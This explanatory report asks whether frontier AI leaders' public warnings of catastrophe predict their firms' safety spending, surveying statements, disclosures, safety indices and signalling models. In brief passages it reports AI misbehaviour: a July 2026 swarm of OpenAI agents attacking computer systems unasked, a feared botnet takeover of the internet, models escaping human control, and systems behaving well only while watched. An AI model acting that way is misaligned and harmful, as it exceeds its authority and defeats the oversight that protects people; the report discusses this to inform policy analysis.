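# Do AI executives' warnings of catastrophe predict their firms' safety investments?

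## What is being compared, and what would count as prediction?

A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest current level of capability. Several leaders of these companies have publicly warned that AI could kill or disempower humanity. In May 2023, some of them signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Their companies have since continued to build more capable models.

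The executives who issue these warnings also have a large say in how their firms spend. They help decide how many chips go to making models safer and how many to making them more capable, whom to hire, and when to hold back a release. We can therefore compare what a leader said with what the firm did, and ask whether an outsider who knew only the statements could have predicted the firm's conduct.

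### The firms and their leaders

| Developer | Country | Best-known models | Leader |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | United States | Claude | Dario Amodei, chief executive; Daniela Amodei, president |
| OpenAI | United States | GPT | Sam Altman |
| Google DeepMind | United Kingdom | Gemini | Demis Hassabis |
| Meta | United States | Llama | Mark Zuckerberg |
| xAI | United States | Grok | Elon Musk |
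| Mistral | France | Mistral | Arthur Mensch |
| DeepSeek | China | DeepSeek | Liang Wenfeng |
| Z.ai (formerly Zhipu) | China | GLM | Zhang Peng |
| Alibaba Cloud | China | Qwen | Eddie Wu |

The fifth firm, still best known as xAI, has had three names in 2026. *xAI is now officially known as SpaceXAI* (Moon, 2026) reports that it became SpaceXAI in July, five months after merging with Musk's rocket company SpaceX. In October Musk announced another change, to SpaceXSI, which *Elon Musk rebrands SpaceXAI following Trump directive* (Chu, 2026) attributes to President Trump's preference for the term "Super Intelligence".

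These firms differ greatly in size. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) counts OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and xAI as the largest frontier developers. Mistral and the three Chinese firms are smaller, but the comparison needs them because a sample limited to firms with outspoken leaders could not show whether outspokenness is associated with safety investment.

Leaders also differ in how much they control. Hassabis runs a subsidiary of Google's parent company, so his warnings and Google's budgets come from different people. Musk and Zuckerberg have far fewer people above them.

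### Catastrophic risk and alignment

Catastrophic risk is the chance that AI causes mass death, lasting loss of human control or human extinction. People could cause such a catastrophe through misuse, for instance by getting a model's help with a biological weapon. An AI system could also cause one through its own behaviour. Alignment is the work meant to prevent this by making AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend and stay open to human correction.

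In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, the economist Gan (2026) describes two reasons to worry more about misalignment as models become more capable: they are more likely to act on goals nobody meant to give them, and they are better able to escape human control. The danger therefore grows with the capability that firms are competing to produce. Gan also models the catastrophe as "absorbing", a term from probability theory for a state that cannot be left, which here means that humans never regain control once they lose it.

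### Safety investment

Safety investment is what a firm gives up to reduce catastrophic risk. Gan describes a frontier developer that must divide its computing power, or compute, among serving customers, developing stronger models and making models safer. Gan assumes, rather than measures, a starting split of 45% for customers, 50% for capability research and 5% for safety. To raise safety's share to 10%, the firm has to take five percentage points from customers or capability research.

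The definition measures how much a firm gives up for safety, regardless of what that achieves. Nobody can observe catastrophes that did not happen, and the return on safety work is largely guesswork. In Gan's calibration, doubling the safety share from 5% to 10% speeds up the growth of safety knowledge by only about a fifth. Delay gives safety researchers more time before each new level of capability arrives, but it also prolongs exposure to the risky models that already exist. If a firm gave up a great deal and got little for it, that would still be evidence that its leaders meant what they said.

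Outsiders can look for the sacrifice in four places:

- compute and money, including revenue lost through delayed or restricted releases
- staff, meaning how many people work on catastrophic risk and whether they can stop anything
- published safety frameworks, in which a company sets out which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them
- conduct after an incident, when caution has an immediate price.

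Frameworks differ from the other items on that list because a framework is itself a written statement. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) sets out what twenty companies promised at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. They said they would name the thresholds at which a severe risk becomes intolerable and, in extreme cases, would not develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep the risk below those thresholds. Such a promise does not restrict a company until a model reaches the threshold.

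*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) points out that a firm's written framework can also understate or overstate its safety work. A firm may write down less than it does because detailed commitments create legal exposure. As an example of overstatement, xAI committed in its framework to share evaluation results, then released Grok 4 without a model card, the document in which developers normally report them.

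### Ordinary product safety

Much of what companies call safety has little to do with catastrophe. They filter out pornography and insults, test for racial bias and add protections for teenage users. A company would pay for most of this even if its chief executive dismissed the risk of extinction, because customers and courts punish firms that neglect it. Even heavy spending on this work is therefore not evidence of concern about catastrophe.

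How safety research is described can also affect how much priority people say it should get. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) cites a survey in which 70% of machine learning experts thought safety research should get "more" or "much more" priority. When the examples of safety research included everyday failings such as biased decisions, the combined share stayed the same, but fewer experts chose "much more".

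Safety work is hard to separate from product work inside a company. Anthropic's web page *Alignment* describes a team that trains Claude to be helpful, harmless and honest and works on the ideal "assistant" persona. This work is alignment by any reasonable definition, and it also makes Claude a better product.

Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, use invented figures to show what a company's compute accounts might look like. They give 4% to "safeguard classifiers", programs that screen for harmful use, and a separate 4% to research that does not advance capabilities, which includes safety research. The split is useful, but it doesn't isolate catastrophic risk. The classifier line would cover both programs that block instructions for making a pathogen, which guard against mass death, and programs that block abusive language, which do not.

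The boundary between safety research and capability research is also blurred. In *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?* (2026), Westover and Sheffield look for a definition that still works when companies "adjust or reframe their activities" to escape it. They concede that no classification will perfectly separate work that speeds up AI progress from work that doesn't. In doubtful cases, they would rather label harmless work "capabilities" than miss real capability work.

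The same strictness makes sense when testing the warnings. If a firm reports one figure for everything it calls safety, that figure is best read as an upper limit on what it gives up to reduce catastrophic risk, and the true amount could be much lower.

### Three senses of "predict"

Even if someone solved these accounting problems and measured each firm's safety investment accurately, "Do the warnings predict it?" could still mean three different things.

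**Across firms.** Do firms whose leaders warn more invest more in safety than other firms? *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) has roughly the right design to test this, although it covers pledges rather than warnings. It scored sixteen companies on how well they had carried out the voluntary commitments of 2023. Companies that signed early tended to score higher, as did members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. But on public reporting, Inflection, one of the first signatories, scored 43%, while Nvidia, which signed later, scored 86%.

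A comparison over time tests whether a firm invests more in safety after its leader warns more. Comparing the firm with its own past mostly holds constant its founders' temperament and its home country. This takes more data, since it requires dated warnings and at least two comparable measurements of investment. Even if investment rises after a warning, the warning may not have caused the rise. For example, if a firm's researchers find that a new model behaves alarmingly, that finding may lead the leader to give a speech about it and the board to enlarge the safety team.

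Executives' warnings add information only if they help an outsider predict safety investment better than a firm's size, wealth and legal duties already do. Rich firms can afford larger safety teams whatever their leaders believe. Firms under a legal duty will comply, or at least appear to. For example, California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish safety frameworks, and *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* notes fines of up to $1 million per violation. A framework published under that law is weak evidence of anyone's private fears. The White House comparison has a similar problem, because Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft were all among the first signatories, so signing early may partly reflect size.

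Added information is the most useful of the three to know about and the hardest to establish. A standard regression on the nine firms, with a constant and one variable each for warnings, size, wealth and legal duties, would have to estimate five numbers from nine observations, which are too few for a trustworthy result. The remaining option is to look for pairs of firms that are alike in most respects but whose leaders talk differently, or for moments when a firm did something that neither its finances nor the law can explain.

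An invented example shows how the senses come apart. Alder and Birch are two AI companies of similar size.

| | Leader's public warnings that year | Share of research compute spent on safety |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Alder, year 1 | 4 | 8% |
| Alder, year 2 | 12 | 8% |
| Birch, year 1 | 0 | 2% |
| Birch, year 2 | 0 | 2% |

The firm with the worried leader spends four times as large a share on safety as the other firm, so the warnings predict the difference between firms very well. They do not predict changes over time, because Alder's share stayed the same when its leader tripled the warnings.

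This pattern could easily arise if Alder's founders were worried from the start, hired people like themselves and fixed the safety share in their first budget, and if the extra speeches in year 2 came because a legislature was debating an AI bill. The warnings would then help a job-seeker choose between the two firms, but a minister who concluded from the year-2 speeches that Alder had become more careful would be wrong. If Alder's country required every AI firm to spend 8% on safety, the warnings would add no information beyond what was in the statute.

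Whether warnings predict investment is also a separate question from whether they are sincere. A leader might believe a warning and still invest little in safety, for fear that a less careful rival would take the lead. A correlation alone cannot show whether a particular warning is cheap talk or a costly signal, because that depends on what the speaker gives up by making it.

### Why anyone has to guess

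AI firms don't publish audited accounts of their safety spending, which is the main reason to try to infer it from speeches. "Today, the world can't see what's going on inside AI labs," Anthropic said when introducing its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (September 2026). According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026), that analysis estimated that safety work used about 6% of the company's research and development compute from 13 to 20 July. This is one firm's estimate of its own work over a single week, so it cannot show a trend.

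In *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, Lifland (2026) proposes that companies regularly report how they divide their compute between AI research, safety research and customers, with outside auditors checking the figures. No such system exists yet, so Epoch AI has to estimate even the total compute each developer uses, let alone the share that goes to safety.

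*How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* (2026) counts each lab's research publications and uses a language model to judge from the titles how likely each one is to be about safety. The method is cheap and anyone can repeat it, but it measures only what firms choose to publish. The author also warns against reading much into the gap between Google DeepMind and its two main rivals, because listing a paper in an index is different from posting it on the front page of a company website.

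So governments, investors and recruits fall back on statements, which vary with the audience. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document a company files before selling shares to the US public, describes the firm to investors. The blogger Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, read it closely and found that it mentions existential risk only briefly and plays down the company's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. An investor who relied on the filing could form quite a different idea of the firm from a voter who relied on Dario Amodei's essays.

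Financial pressure makes the problem worse. In *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox*, Mills (2026) describes OpenAI and Anthropic preparing to go public at multi-trillion-dollar valuations, which they can justify only by releasing better and better models. Mills also reports doubts about the independence of outside evaluators, some of whom have close ties to the industry. In the foreword to Anthropic's *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026), Daniela Amodei writes of the company's progress that she "wouldn’t expect anyone to take that on faith".

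### The AI Safety Index

The nearest thing to a common measure is the *AI Safety Index* (2026), a recurring report card from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology. The July 2026 edition covers the same nine firms. The institute's staff gathered evidence up to 3 June 2026 on 37 indicators in six domains: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance and accountability, and information sharing. Seven outside experts then graded the firms in the domains they knew best, choosing their own weights, and the institute averaged the results. Most of the evidence is public. The rest comes from a voluntary 35-question survey, which only Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai answered. The institute acknowledges that it cannot independently verify companies' claims and that poor transparency is hard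 to distinguish from poor practice.

Another weakness of the Index as a test of the warnings is that some of its indicators give credit for public statements. One rates whether a company's leaders publicly acknowledge catastrophic risk, and another whether the company endorsed an October 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists agree it is safe. A leader's warnings therefore raise the firm's overall grade a little by themselves, which builds in some correlation between the two. Grades for single domains, such as safety frameworks, are less affected. None of the 37 indicators measures safety compute or budgets.

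The Future of Life Institute, which publishes the Index, called publicly in 2023 for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. It credits one of the Index's reviewers, David Krueger, with initiating that year's extinction statement. A reader who thinks the warnings are overblown may reasonably discount the panel's standard for adequate safety, but the ranking of firms depends less on that standard.

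## What have AI company leaders said about catastrophic risk?

### The statement of May 2023

The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from AI, published the extinction statement on 30 May 2023. Its signatories agreed only that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war, so a chief executive could sign without promising to change anything. DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023) reports that they left open how severe the risk was, how to reduce it and who should do so.

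The table sorts the company staff among the first fifty signatories of the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*. The organisers confirmed signatories by email or personal contact, according to the center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release*.

| Company | Chief executive among the first fifty? | Other staff among the first fifty |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | Yes, Sam Altman | Ilya Sutskever, Mira Murati, John Schulman, Wojciech Zaremba |
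| Google DeepMind | Yes, Demis Hassabis | Shane Legg, Lila Ibrahim, David Silver, Ian Goodfellow |
| Anthropic | Yes, Dario Amodei | Daniela Amodei |
| Inflection AI | Yes, Mustafa Suleyman | None |
| Stability AI | Yes, Emad Mostaque | None |
| xAI | No | Igor Babuschkin, Tony Wu |
| Microsoft | No | Kevin Scott, Eric Horvitz |
| Google | No | James Manyika, Marian Croak |
| Meta | No | None |

Only three of the five chief executives run firms in this comparison. The fifty don't include Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg, Microsoft's Satya Nadella, Google's Sundar Pichai, Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia, or the heads of Mistral and the three Chinese developers. Staff signatures don't establish what these leaders thought. Scott, who signed, was Microsoft's chief technology officer, but Nadella may not have shared his view.

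The post that announced the statement, *Statement on AI extinction signed by AGI labs top academics*, lists executives from Microsoft and Google among the signatories, "but notably not Meta". Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Yann LeCun of Meta, head the list, but LeCun did not sign.

However, a missing signature is weaker evidence than a signature. Earlier that year, Musk had signed an open letter calling for a pause in building larger AI systems, a much stronger demand than the one-sentence statement made.

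### Sam Altman

Altman began warning about AI before OpenAI was founded, and his tone has changed several times since. In February 2015 he wrote on his blog that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". A few months later he said that AI would most likely end the world, but there would be great companies in the meantime. In January 2023 he described the worst case as "lights out for all of us".

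Altman then softened his warnings, according to Garrison Lovely, a journalist who has collected tech executives' remarks on existential risk. When senators asked him a similar worst-case question under oath in May 2023, he did not mention extinction, although he signed the extinction statement that same month. Late in 2023, shortly before OpenAI's board fired him, he told an interviewer, "I actually don't think we're all going to go extinct." In his September 2024 essay *The Intelligence Age*, he names one risk, changes to employment, and plays it down.

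The milder tone lasted well into 2025. In June he wrote that the takeoff towards superintelligence had started and that it was so far "much less weird than it seems like it should be". In October he answered "Yes" when an interviewer asked whether he still thought superintelligence was the greatest threat to the existence of mankind.

These remarks contradict each other less than they seem to, because the greatest threat to humanity can still be unlikely to happen. In December 2024 Altman also said that many safety concerns don't apply at the moment when artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people across most mental work, arrives. He placed the danger later, on the way to superintelligence. But anyone judging his alarm by his public remarks would have reached quite different conclusions in January 2023, September 2024 and October 2025.

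The choice of collection also affects how Altman's statements appear to change over time. ControlAI, a campaign group, keeps a dated list of warnings by industry leaders. It has no entries for Altman between May 2023 and June 2025, so it omits the milder statements he made in that period. Lovely set out to record how executives talk about the risk, including when they dismiss it, and so captured the period when Altman's warnings softened.

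### Dario Amodei

In 2017, four years before Anthropic was founded, Amodei said that AGI destroying humanity was the extreme end of people's fears, and that he knew of no reason in principle why it couldn't happen. His best-known estimate comes from an October 2023 podcast, where he put the chance that "something goes really quite catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilization" at between 10% and 25%.

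People often misreport Amodei's figure. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, gives it as the probability that AI destroys humanity. Amodei was combining the risks of models going wrong by themselves, people or states misusing them, AI setting off conflict between states, and society failing to cope. Civilisation could survive such a catastrophe. His probability for extinction alone can't be higher than his total, and it may be much lower.

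He too was more optimistic for a time. In October 2024 he published *Machines of Loving Grace*, an essay of about 14,000 words on how well things could go, which Lovely reads as partly a response to his reputation as a "doomer". When asked for his probability of doom that November, he said he had never liked the term. He wanted to measure risks as they came up and disrupt the economy as little as possible, because "the last thing we wanna do is slow down".

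By September 2025, Amodei put the chance that things go "really, really badly" at 25%, the top of his earlier range. In January 2026 he published a long warning, *The Adolescence of Technology*, which Kahn (2026) covers in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*. That month Amodei said that we were "considerably closer to real danger in 2026 than we were in 2023".

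### Demis Hassabis and Sundar Pichai

Hassabis's warnings have been more consistent but less specific. He signed the May 2023 statement on extinction risk from AI. That October he said the world must take AI's risks as seriously as climate change and couldn't afford the same delay in responding. In February 2025 he called it "insane" to think there was nothing to worry about. ControlAI's entries for him contain no percentage. In 2011 his co-founder Shane Legg put the chance of human extinction within a year of something like human-level AI at "maybe 5%, maybe 50%."

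Pichai is responsible for Google's budgets, so his views may matter more for safety investment than Hassabis's. He seems to take the risk seriously but expect it to resolve itself. In April 2023 he told CBS that the downside of AI was that humanity at some point loses control of it. In June 2025 he called the underlying risk "actually pretty high", but said he was optimistic because a high enough risk would bring all of humanity together to prevent the catastrophe.

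Expecting the danger to prompt a response is an odd reason for optimism in someone who runs one of the companies creating the risk, because if everyone expects this, everyone can wait for someone else to act.

### Elon Musk

In 2014 Musk said AI was probably the biggest existential threat, and in 2018 he called it "far more dangerous than nukes". In February 2025 he gave an 80% chance of a good outcome and "only 20% chance of annihilation". A month later he told Senator Ted Cruz it was "20% likely, maybe 10%" that killer robots would annihilate humanity within five to ten years. Unlike Amodei's number, this estimate is about extinction. In February 2026 he said it would be "foolish to assume that there's any way to maintain control" over something vastly more intelligent than people.

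People have doubted Musk's sincerity since he began giving these warnings. Lovely quotes an account from Cade Metz's book *Genius Makers* of a dinner at which Zuckerberg and his researchers tried to talk Musk out of his fears. Musk told them, "I genuinely believe this is dangerous," but none of them could tell whether he believed what he was saying or was posturing. He later founded his own AI company, which is consistent with both sincere fear and posturing.

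### September 2026

The public argument changed abruptly when Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned and accused the frontier labs in a post of "gambling with our lives". The post drew over 110 million views, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, publicly backed Coxon, putting the odds of human extinction within a decade above 10% and saying Anthropic had no plan for keeping superintelligence under human control. Some readers saw this as a communications blunder and others as fear marketing ahead of Anthropic's share sale.

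Amodei, who had said that slowing down was the last thing anyone wanted, responded within days in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). He wrote, "We must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models," because AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer as it increasingly helped to build the next generation of AI. He also cited an incident in July, when a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. Amodei thought that within six to twelve months an equally misaligned but more capable swarm might take over the whole internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and potentially do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

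He proposed three steps:

1. Each company gives outside evaluators lasting access much like that of its own employees.
2. Companies in democracies agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic committed only to the first. Amodei said explicitly that pacing does not mean halting training. In November he followed the essay with *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, which sets out a plan for legislation.

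Amodei also explained why he had not asked for this earlier. He wrote that a pause would have made little sense in 2023 because the models were too weak to teach anyone much about controlling stronger ones. He compared studying them to learning about human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He argued that current models are informative enough for an extra year or two to be well spent. This position is coherent, and it fits his 2024 remark better than a change of heart would. It also means that he never opposed slowing down in principle, and that he asked for it when Anthropic was, as the critic Karpf (2026) put it in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, winning the race.

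Altman joined in the same weekend. ABC7 Los Angeles' *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity* (2026) reports that he wanted companies to start coordinating on safety without waiting for legislation. He wrote that pacing doesn't mean stopping, but that development "should be slower than it otherwise could be". Karpf reports that Musk also responded favourably. So the heads of three rival American developers had, for the moment, roughly the same public position.

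### Huang, Zuckerberg and Nadella

Huang, who sells chips to frontier developers but does not run one, dismisses catastrophic risk more forcefully than any other industry leader. In 2023 he told a *New Yorker* writer that AI was "no different than how microwaves work" and that he had never worried about it. In an interview covered in CBS News' *Nvidia's Jensen Huang rejects AI extinction warnings as "doomsday narratives"* (2026), he called predictions that AI could soon destroy humanity irresponsible. According to Hong's *‘They must be doing it for ulterior reasons’* (2026), he suspects other AI leaders of making such predictions for "ulterior reasons".

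Hong's article reports that Huang gave AI doomsday a 0% chance. The fuller wording in *There's a '0% chance' AI will end the world by 2030* (Hussein, 2026) shows that he was talking about 2030. Amodei could agree with that and keep his 25% estimate, since he attached no date to it.

*Enough predictions* (Scribner, 2026) reports that Huang called Hinton's estimate of a 10% to 20% chance that AI causes societal collapse "not grounded on science". Hinton more or less agrees, since he has called such figures a "wild guess". But the lack of evidence for his estimate doesn't show that the risk is zero, and Huang has no research behind his confidence either. Huang also has a financial interest in the answer, because Nvidia would probably sell fewer chips if AI development slowed.

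Zuckerberg's view has changed less than anyone's. In 2016 he called fear of an AI takeover "more hysterical" than valid and compared it to worrying about plane crashes before anyone had built a plane. In April 2024 he said that nothing the field would work on in the next year was close to an existential risk, which left later years open. In September 2026, as his main rivals were calling for a slower pace, he replied that labs already have a "strong natural incentive" to avoid misalignment because nobody wants an agent that disobeys them. He sees market incentives and legal liability as the best safeguards, according to Kitson's *Meta chief pushes back on AI slowdown calls* (2026). Reuters' *Zuckerberg pushes back against industrywide AI slowdown* (2026) reports that he accepted that firms could pause over safety concerns but left the decision to each company.

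The market argument works for ordinary failures, because a customer notices when an agent deletes the wrong files and takes the business elsewhere. It works much less well for a system that behaves well only while it has to, and not at all for a catastrophe that kills the customers. Alexandr Wang, Zuckerberg's chief AI officer, wrote in March 2025, when he still ran Scale AI, that the worst foreseeable outcome of a state-led rush to superintelligence was "omnicide".

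Nadella mostly changes the subject when asked about catastrophic risk. In February 2023 an interviewer raised Altman's "lights out" scenario, and Nadella agreed that runaway AI would be "a real problem". He proposed starting with uses where people are clearly in charge. By June he said he was "not at all worried about AGI showing up, or showing up fast", and talked instead about what the industrial revolution had failed to bring to the part of the world where he grew up.

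### Mistral and the Chinese developers

There is far less to report for Arthur Mensch of Mistral, Liang Wenfeng of DeepSeek, Zhang Peng of Z.ai and Eddie Wu of Alibaba Cloud. ControlAI quotes none of them among its industry leaders, and Lovely's collection covers American companies. Martindale (2026), in *AI leaders clash over safety fears*, found that Western frontier developers favoured outside governance in September 2026 and that supporters of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, were far less keen. All four firms release such models, but a finding about open-weight supporters as a group is not enough to attribute an opinion to any of the four men.

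### Interviews, essays, testimony and filings

The same claim is riskier for a leader to make in some settings than in others. Leaders answer on the spot in an interview and can later say they were speaking loosely. A signed essay takes deliberation, and critics will quote it for years. A knowingly false statement under oath can be a crime.

Altman was asked much the same worst-case question twice in 2023, at a public event in January and before the Senate in May. He mentioned extinction only at the event. Two answers can't establish a habit, and the oath may have made him more cautious, since witnesses can be punished for false statements but not for understatement. Still, the hearing was the place to raise extinction if he wanted legislators to act on that risk.

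A securities filing works almost the other way round. Investors can sue a company for leaving a serious risk out of its prospectus but are unlikely to sue it for listing too many, so lawyers include every risk they can think of. When Coxon resigned, Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026) was already raising the question of how the lawyers on Anthropic's share sale would handle the end of civilisation as a risk factor.

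### Anthropic's prospectus

In a filing on 26 October 2026, Anthropic told investors of concerns that advanced AI could "pose catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", particularly if people misuse or weaponise it or let it operate with a high degree of autonomy. It acknowledged that such concerns exist "within our organization". It also warned that AI might progress "beyond our ability to evaluate and safeguard new models", and that a catastrophe could exceed what the whole insurance industry can cover.

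Nolan counts about 94 pages of risk factors in Anthropic's IPO filing, which is roughly 300 pages long. Ortutay (2026), in *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*, counts 93 pages out of 335, and 38 out of more than 250 for SpaceX, which owns xAI. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, reports that Anthropic's risk section has 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 in Meta's filing.

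The length is a poor guide to how much Anthropic fears catastrophe. Mills also lists Quantinuum, a quantum computing company, at 50,400 words, though its machines are not generally seen as a threat to civilisation. Many of Anthropic's pages deal with retaining staff, opposition to data centres and a dispute with the Pentagon. The filing stands out for its existential language, and Mills calls Anthropic the first company in modern history to go that far.

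Critics nevertheless think the prospectus plays down the danger. Mowshowitz notes that existential risk appears only in the passive voice, and that the company treats most alignment problems as prosaic. The passive leaves out who holds the concerns, whereas Amodei spoke of "my chance" of a catastrophe on the 2023 podcast. Anthropic also tends to describe the harm as harm to itself, warning that if capabilities outrun safety measures, the result "could adversely affect our business". Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, complains that the company says little about the risks to everybody else. This is largely because the law requires a prospectus to warn the people buying the company's shares.

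In his September essay, Amodei wrote that using AI to build better AI "must be pursued very carefully, if at all". Anthropic filed its prospectus about six weeks later. As Mowshowitz reads it, AI that builds better AI is the core of the business plan, and Anthropic tells investors that it will lose to its rivals without this process. A company could hold both views if it thinks the process is dangerous but unavoidable, though investors heard mainly that it was unavoidable.

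The warning in Anthropic's prospectus did not visibly hurt its share sale. The company raised $81.3 billion in November, and its shares closed their first day 17% above the offer price, according to Direct Message News' *Anthropic's prospectus warns of "existential risks to humanity"* (2026).

### What large listed companies acknowledge

Chief executives' remarks are a small and colourful sample of what companies tell the public. *Unmitigated?* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) covers more routine disclosures. The team, mostly from MIT FutureTech, gathered 539 public documents from the world's 100 largest listed companies and a random 100 of the next 900, including an annual report from every company. A language model checked the relevant passages against a list of 24 AI risks, and people reviewed the results. The team counted a risk as acknowledged if a company recognised it as real or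 relevant, even if the company described no action to address it.

Even by that easy standard, 32 of the 100 largest companies acknowledged no AI risk. Saeri and colleagues compared how many companies acknowledged each risk with severity ratings from 272 experts and found no relationship (rank correlation −0.16, confidence interval −0.54 to 0.28). None of the 100 acknowledged the risk that competition might lead companies to release unsafe systems, which the experts had rated among the five most severe.

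Thirteen of the 100 firms develop general-purpose AI, among them Alphabet, Meta and Alibaba. Eleven of those (85%) acknowledged that AI can discriminate, but only two (15%) acknowledged misalignment. One more acknowledgement would raise either figure by about eight percentage points, but a gap of eleven to two is hard to attribute to chance.

The researchers drew their sample from listed companies in December 2025, so it leaves out Anthropic and OpenAI, which were both private then and whose leaders are among the most outspoken. The 15% figure therefore describes the quieter part of the industry, not frontier developers in general. The figure does show that a firm can build general-purpose AI without feeling pressure to mention misalignment in its public documents.

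### Coding the leaders

We give each leader one of four labels so that we can compare the warnings with what firms do. "Warning" means he has said AI could cause a catastrophe and has not publicly played the danger down. "Mixed" means he has done both. "Dismissive" means he rejects the danger or says it is a concern for later. "Silent" means he is not among the first fifty signatories and is not quoted in either collection of quotations.

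| Leader | Code | Main evidence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | Warning | Signed in 2023; 10% to 25% chance of catastrophe; called for a slower pace in September 2026 |
| Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind | Warning | Signed in 2023; compared the risks to climate change; called dismissal "insane" |
| Elon Musk, xAI | Warning | Signed the 2023 pause letter; 10% to 20% chance of annihilation |
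| Sam Altman, OpenAI | Mixed | Signed in 2023; denied later that year that extinction was coming; "Yes" in October 2025; called for a slower pace in September 2026 |
| Mark Zuckerberg, Meta | Dismissive | "More hysterical" in 2016; relied on market incentives in September 2026 |
| Arthur Mensch, Mistral | Silent | No statement in these sources |
| Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek | Silent | No statement in these sources |
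| Zhang Peng, Z.ai | Silent | No statement in these sources |
| Eddie Wu, Alibaba Cloud | Silent | No statement in these sources |
| *Outside the nine firms:* | | |
| Sundar Pichai, Google | Mixed | Called the risk "pretty high" and himself optimistic |
| Satya Nadella, Microsoft | Mixed | Runaway AI "a real problem" in February 2023; "not at all worried" about AGI by June |
| Jensen Huang, Nvidia | Dismissive | Never worried in 2023; "doomsday narratives" in 2026 |

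Altman is the hardest to classify. Judged only on his statements since October 2025, he would count as an executive who warns of catastrophe, and a test of change over time should classify him that way from then on. Amodei's classification doesn't change, because when he spoke in 2024 about not slowing down, he was giving a view about policy and didn't deny the danger.

The four silent entries are provisional. ControlAI was looking for warnings and Lovely for American executives, so a single interview in French or Chinese could change how any of these men is classified. They also lead the four smaller firms, all outside the United States and Britain. If those firms turn out to invest less in safety, it will be hard to tell whether the difference is related to their leaders' silence, the firms' size or their home country.

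## When does a warning tell outsiders anything?

A label such as "Warning" or "Mixed" records what a leader said. How much an outsider should learn from the statement depends on what the leader wants listeners to do and what he loses by making it. Economists have studied both factors since the 1970s, mostly for job applicants, sellers and advisers, and their models apply fairly well to chief executives.

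### Cheap talk

A message is cheap talk if sending it requires no sacrifice and commits the sender to nothing. Cheap talk can still be informative when the sender has no reason to lie, as among members of a bomb disposal squad, an example Dean (2017) gives in *Cheap Talk*. But when one side's gain is the other's loss, the listener should ignore the message. Wolitzky (2024), in *Lecture 4*, adds the case of a sender who wants the same action whatever the truth is. For example, a founder who wants investors to buy shares regardless can't tell them anything useful about whether to buy.

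Communication can also fail between people who want the same thing. In what economists call a babbling equilibrium, the sender's words are unrelated to what he knows and the listener ignores them, so neither has a reason to change. A regulator who has decided that all talk of extinction is hype will learn nothing even from an honest warning.

Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, analyzed the cases between these extremes. Suppose a chief executive knows how dangerous AI is on a scale from 0 to 1. A regulator knows only that every value is equally likely, and she must choose how strict to make the rules. She wants the strictness to match the danger, while he wants it to exceed the danger by a small amount, b, perhaps because his smaller rivals would struggle to comply. Each of them loses the square of the difference between the strictness they want and the strictness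 they get.

He cannot credibly report an exact figure. If she believed exact figures, he would add b to the true one, and she would then have reason to stop believing him. He can still send a coarse message, such as "low", "moderate" or "severe", in which each word covers a range of values. For him to use the words honestly, he must be indifferent between two neighbouring words when the danger lies exactly on their border. That condition makes each range wider than the one below it by 4b. If the lowest range has width x and there are N ranges, their widths add up to Nx + 2N(N − 1)b. They have to cover the whole scale, so this sum equals 1, and x is positive only if

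2N(N − 1)b < 1.

With b = 0.05, the left side is 0.6 for three messages and 1.2 for four, so he can use at most three. With b = 0.25, the left side is 1 for two messages, which leaves the lower range with no width. He therefore sends the same message whatever he knows, and the regulator sets the rules for the average danger of 0.5.

The direction of the gap matters as much as its size. The table gives the ranges for a gap of 0.05, first for a leader who wants slightly stricter rules than the regulator does, then for one who wants slightly laxer rules.

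| Message | Danger if he wants stricter rules | Danger if he wants laxer rules |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "Low" | 0 to 0.13 | 0 to 0.53 |
| "Moderate" | 0.13 to 0.47 | 0.53 to 0.87 |
| "Severe" | 0.47 to 1 | 0.87 to 1 |

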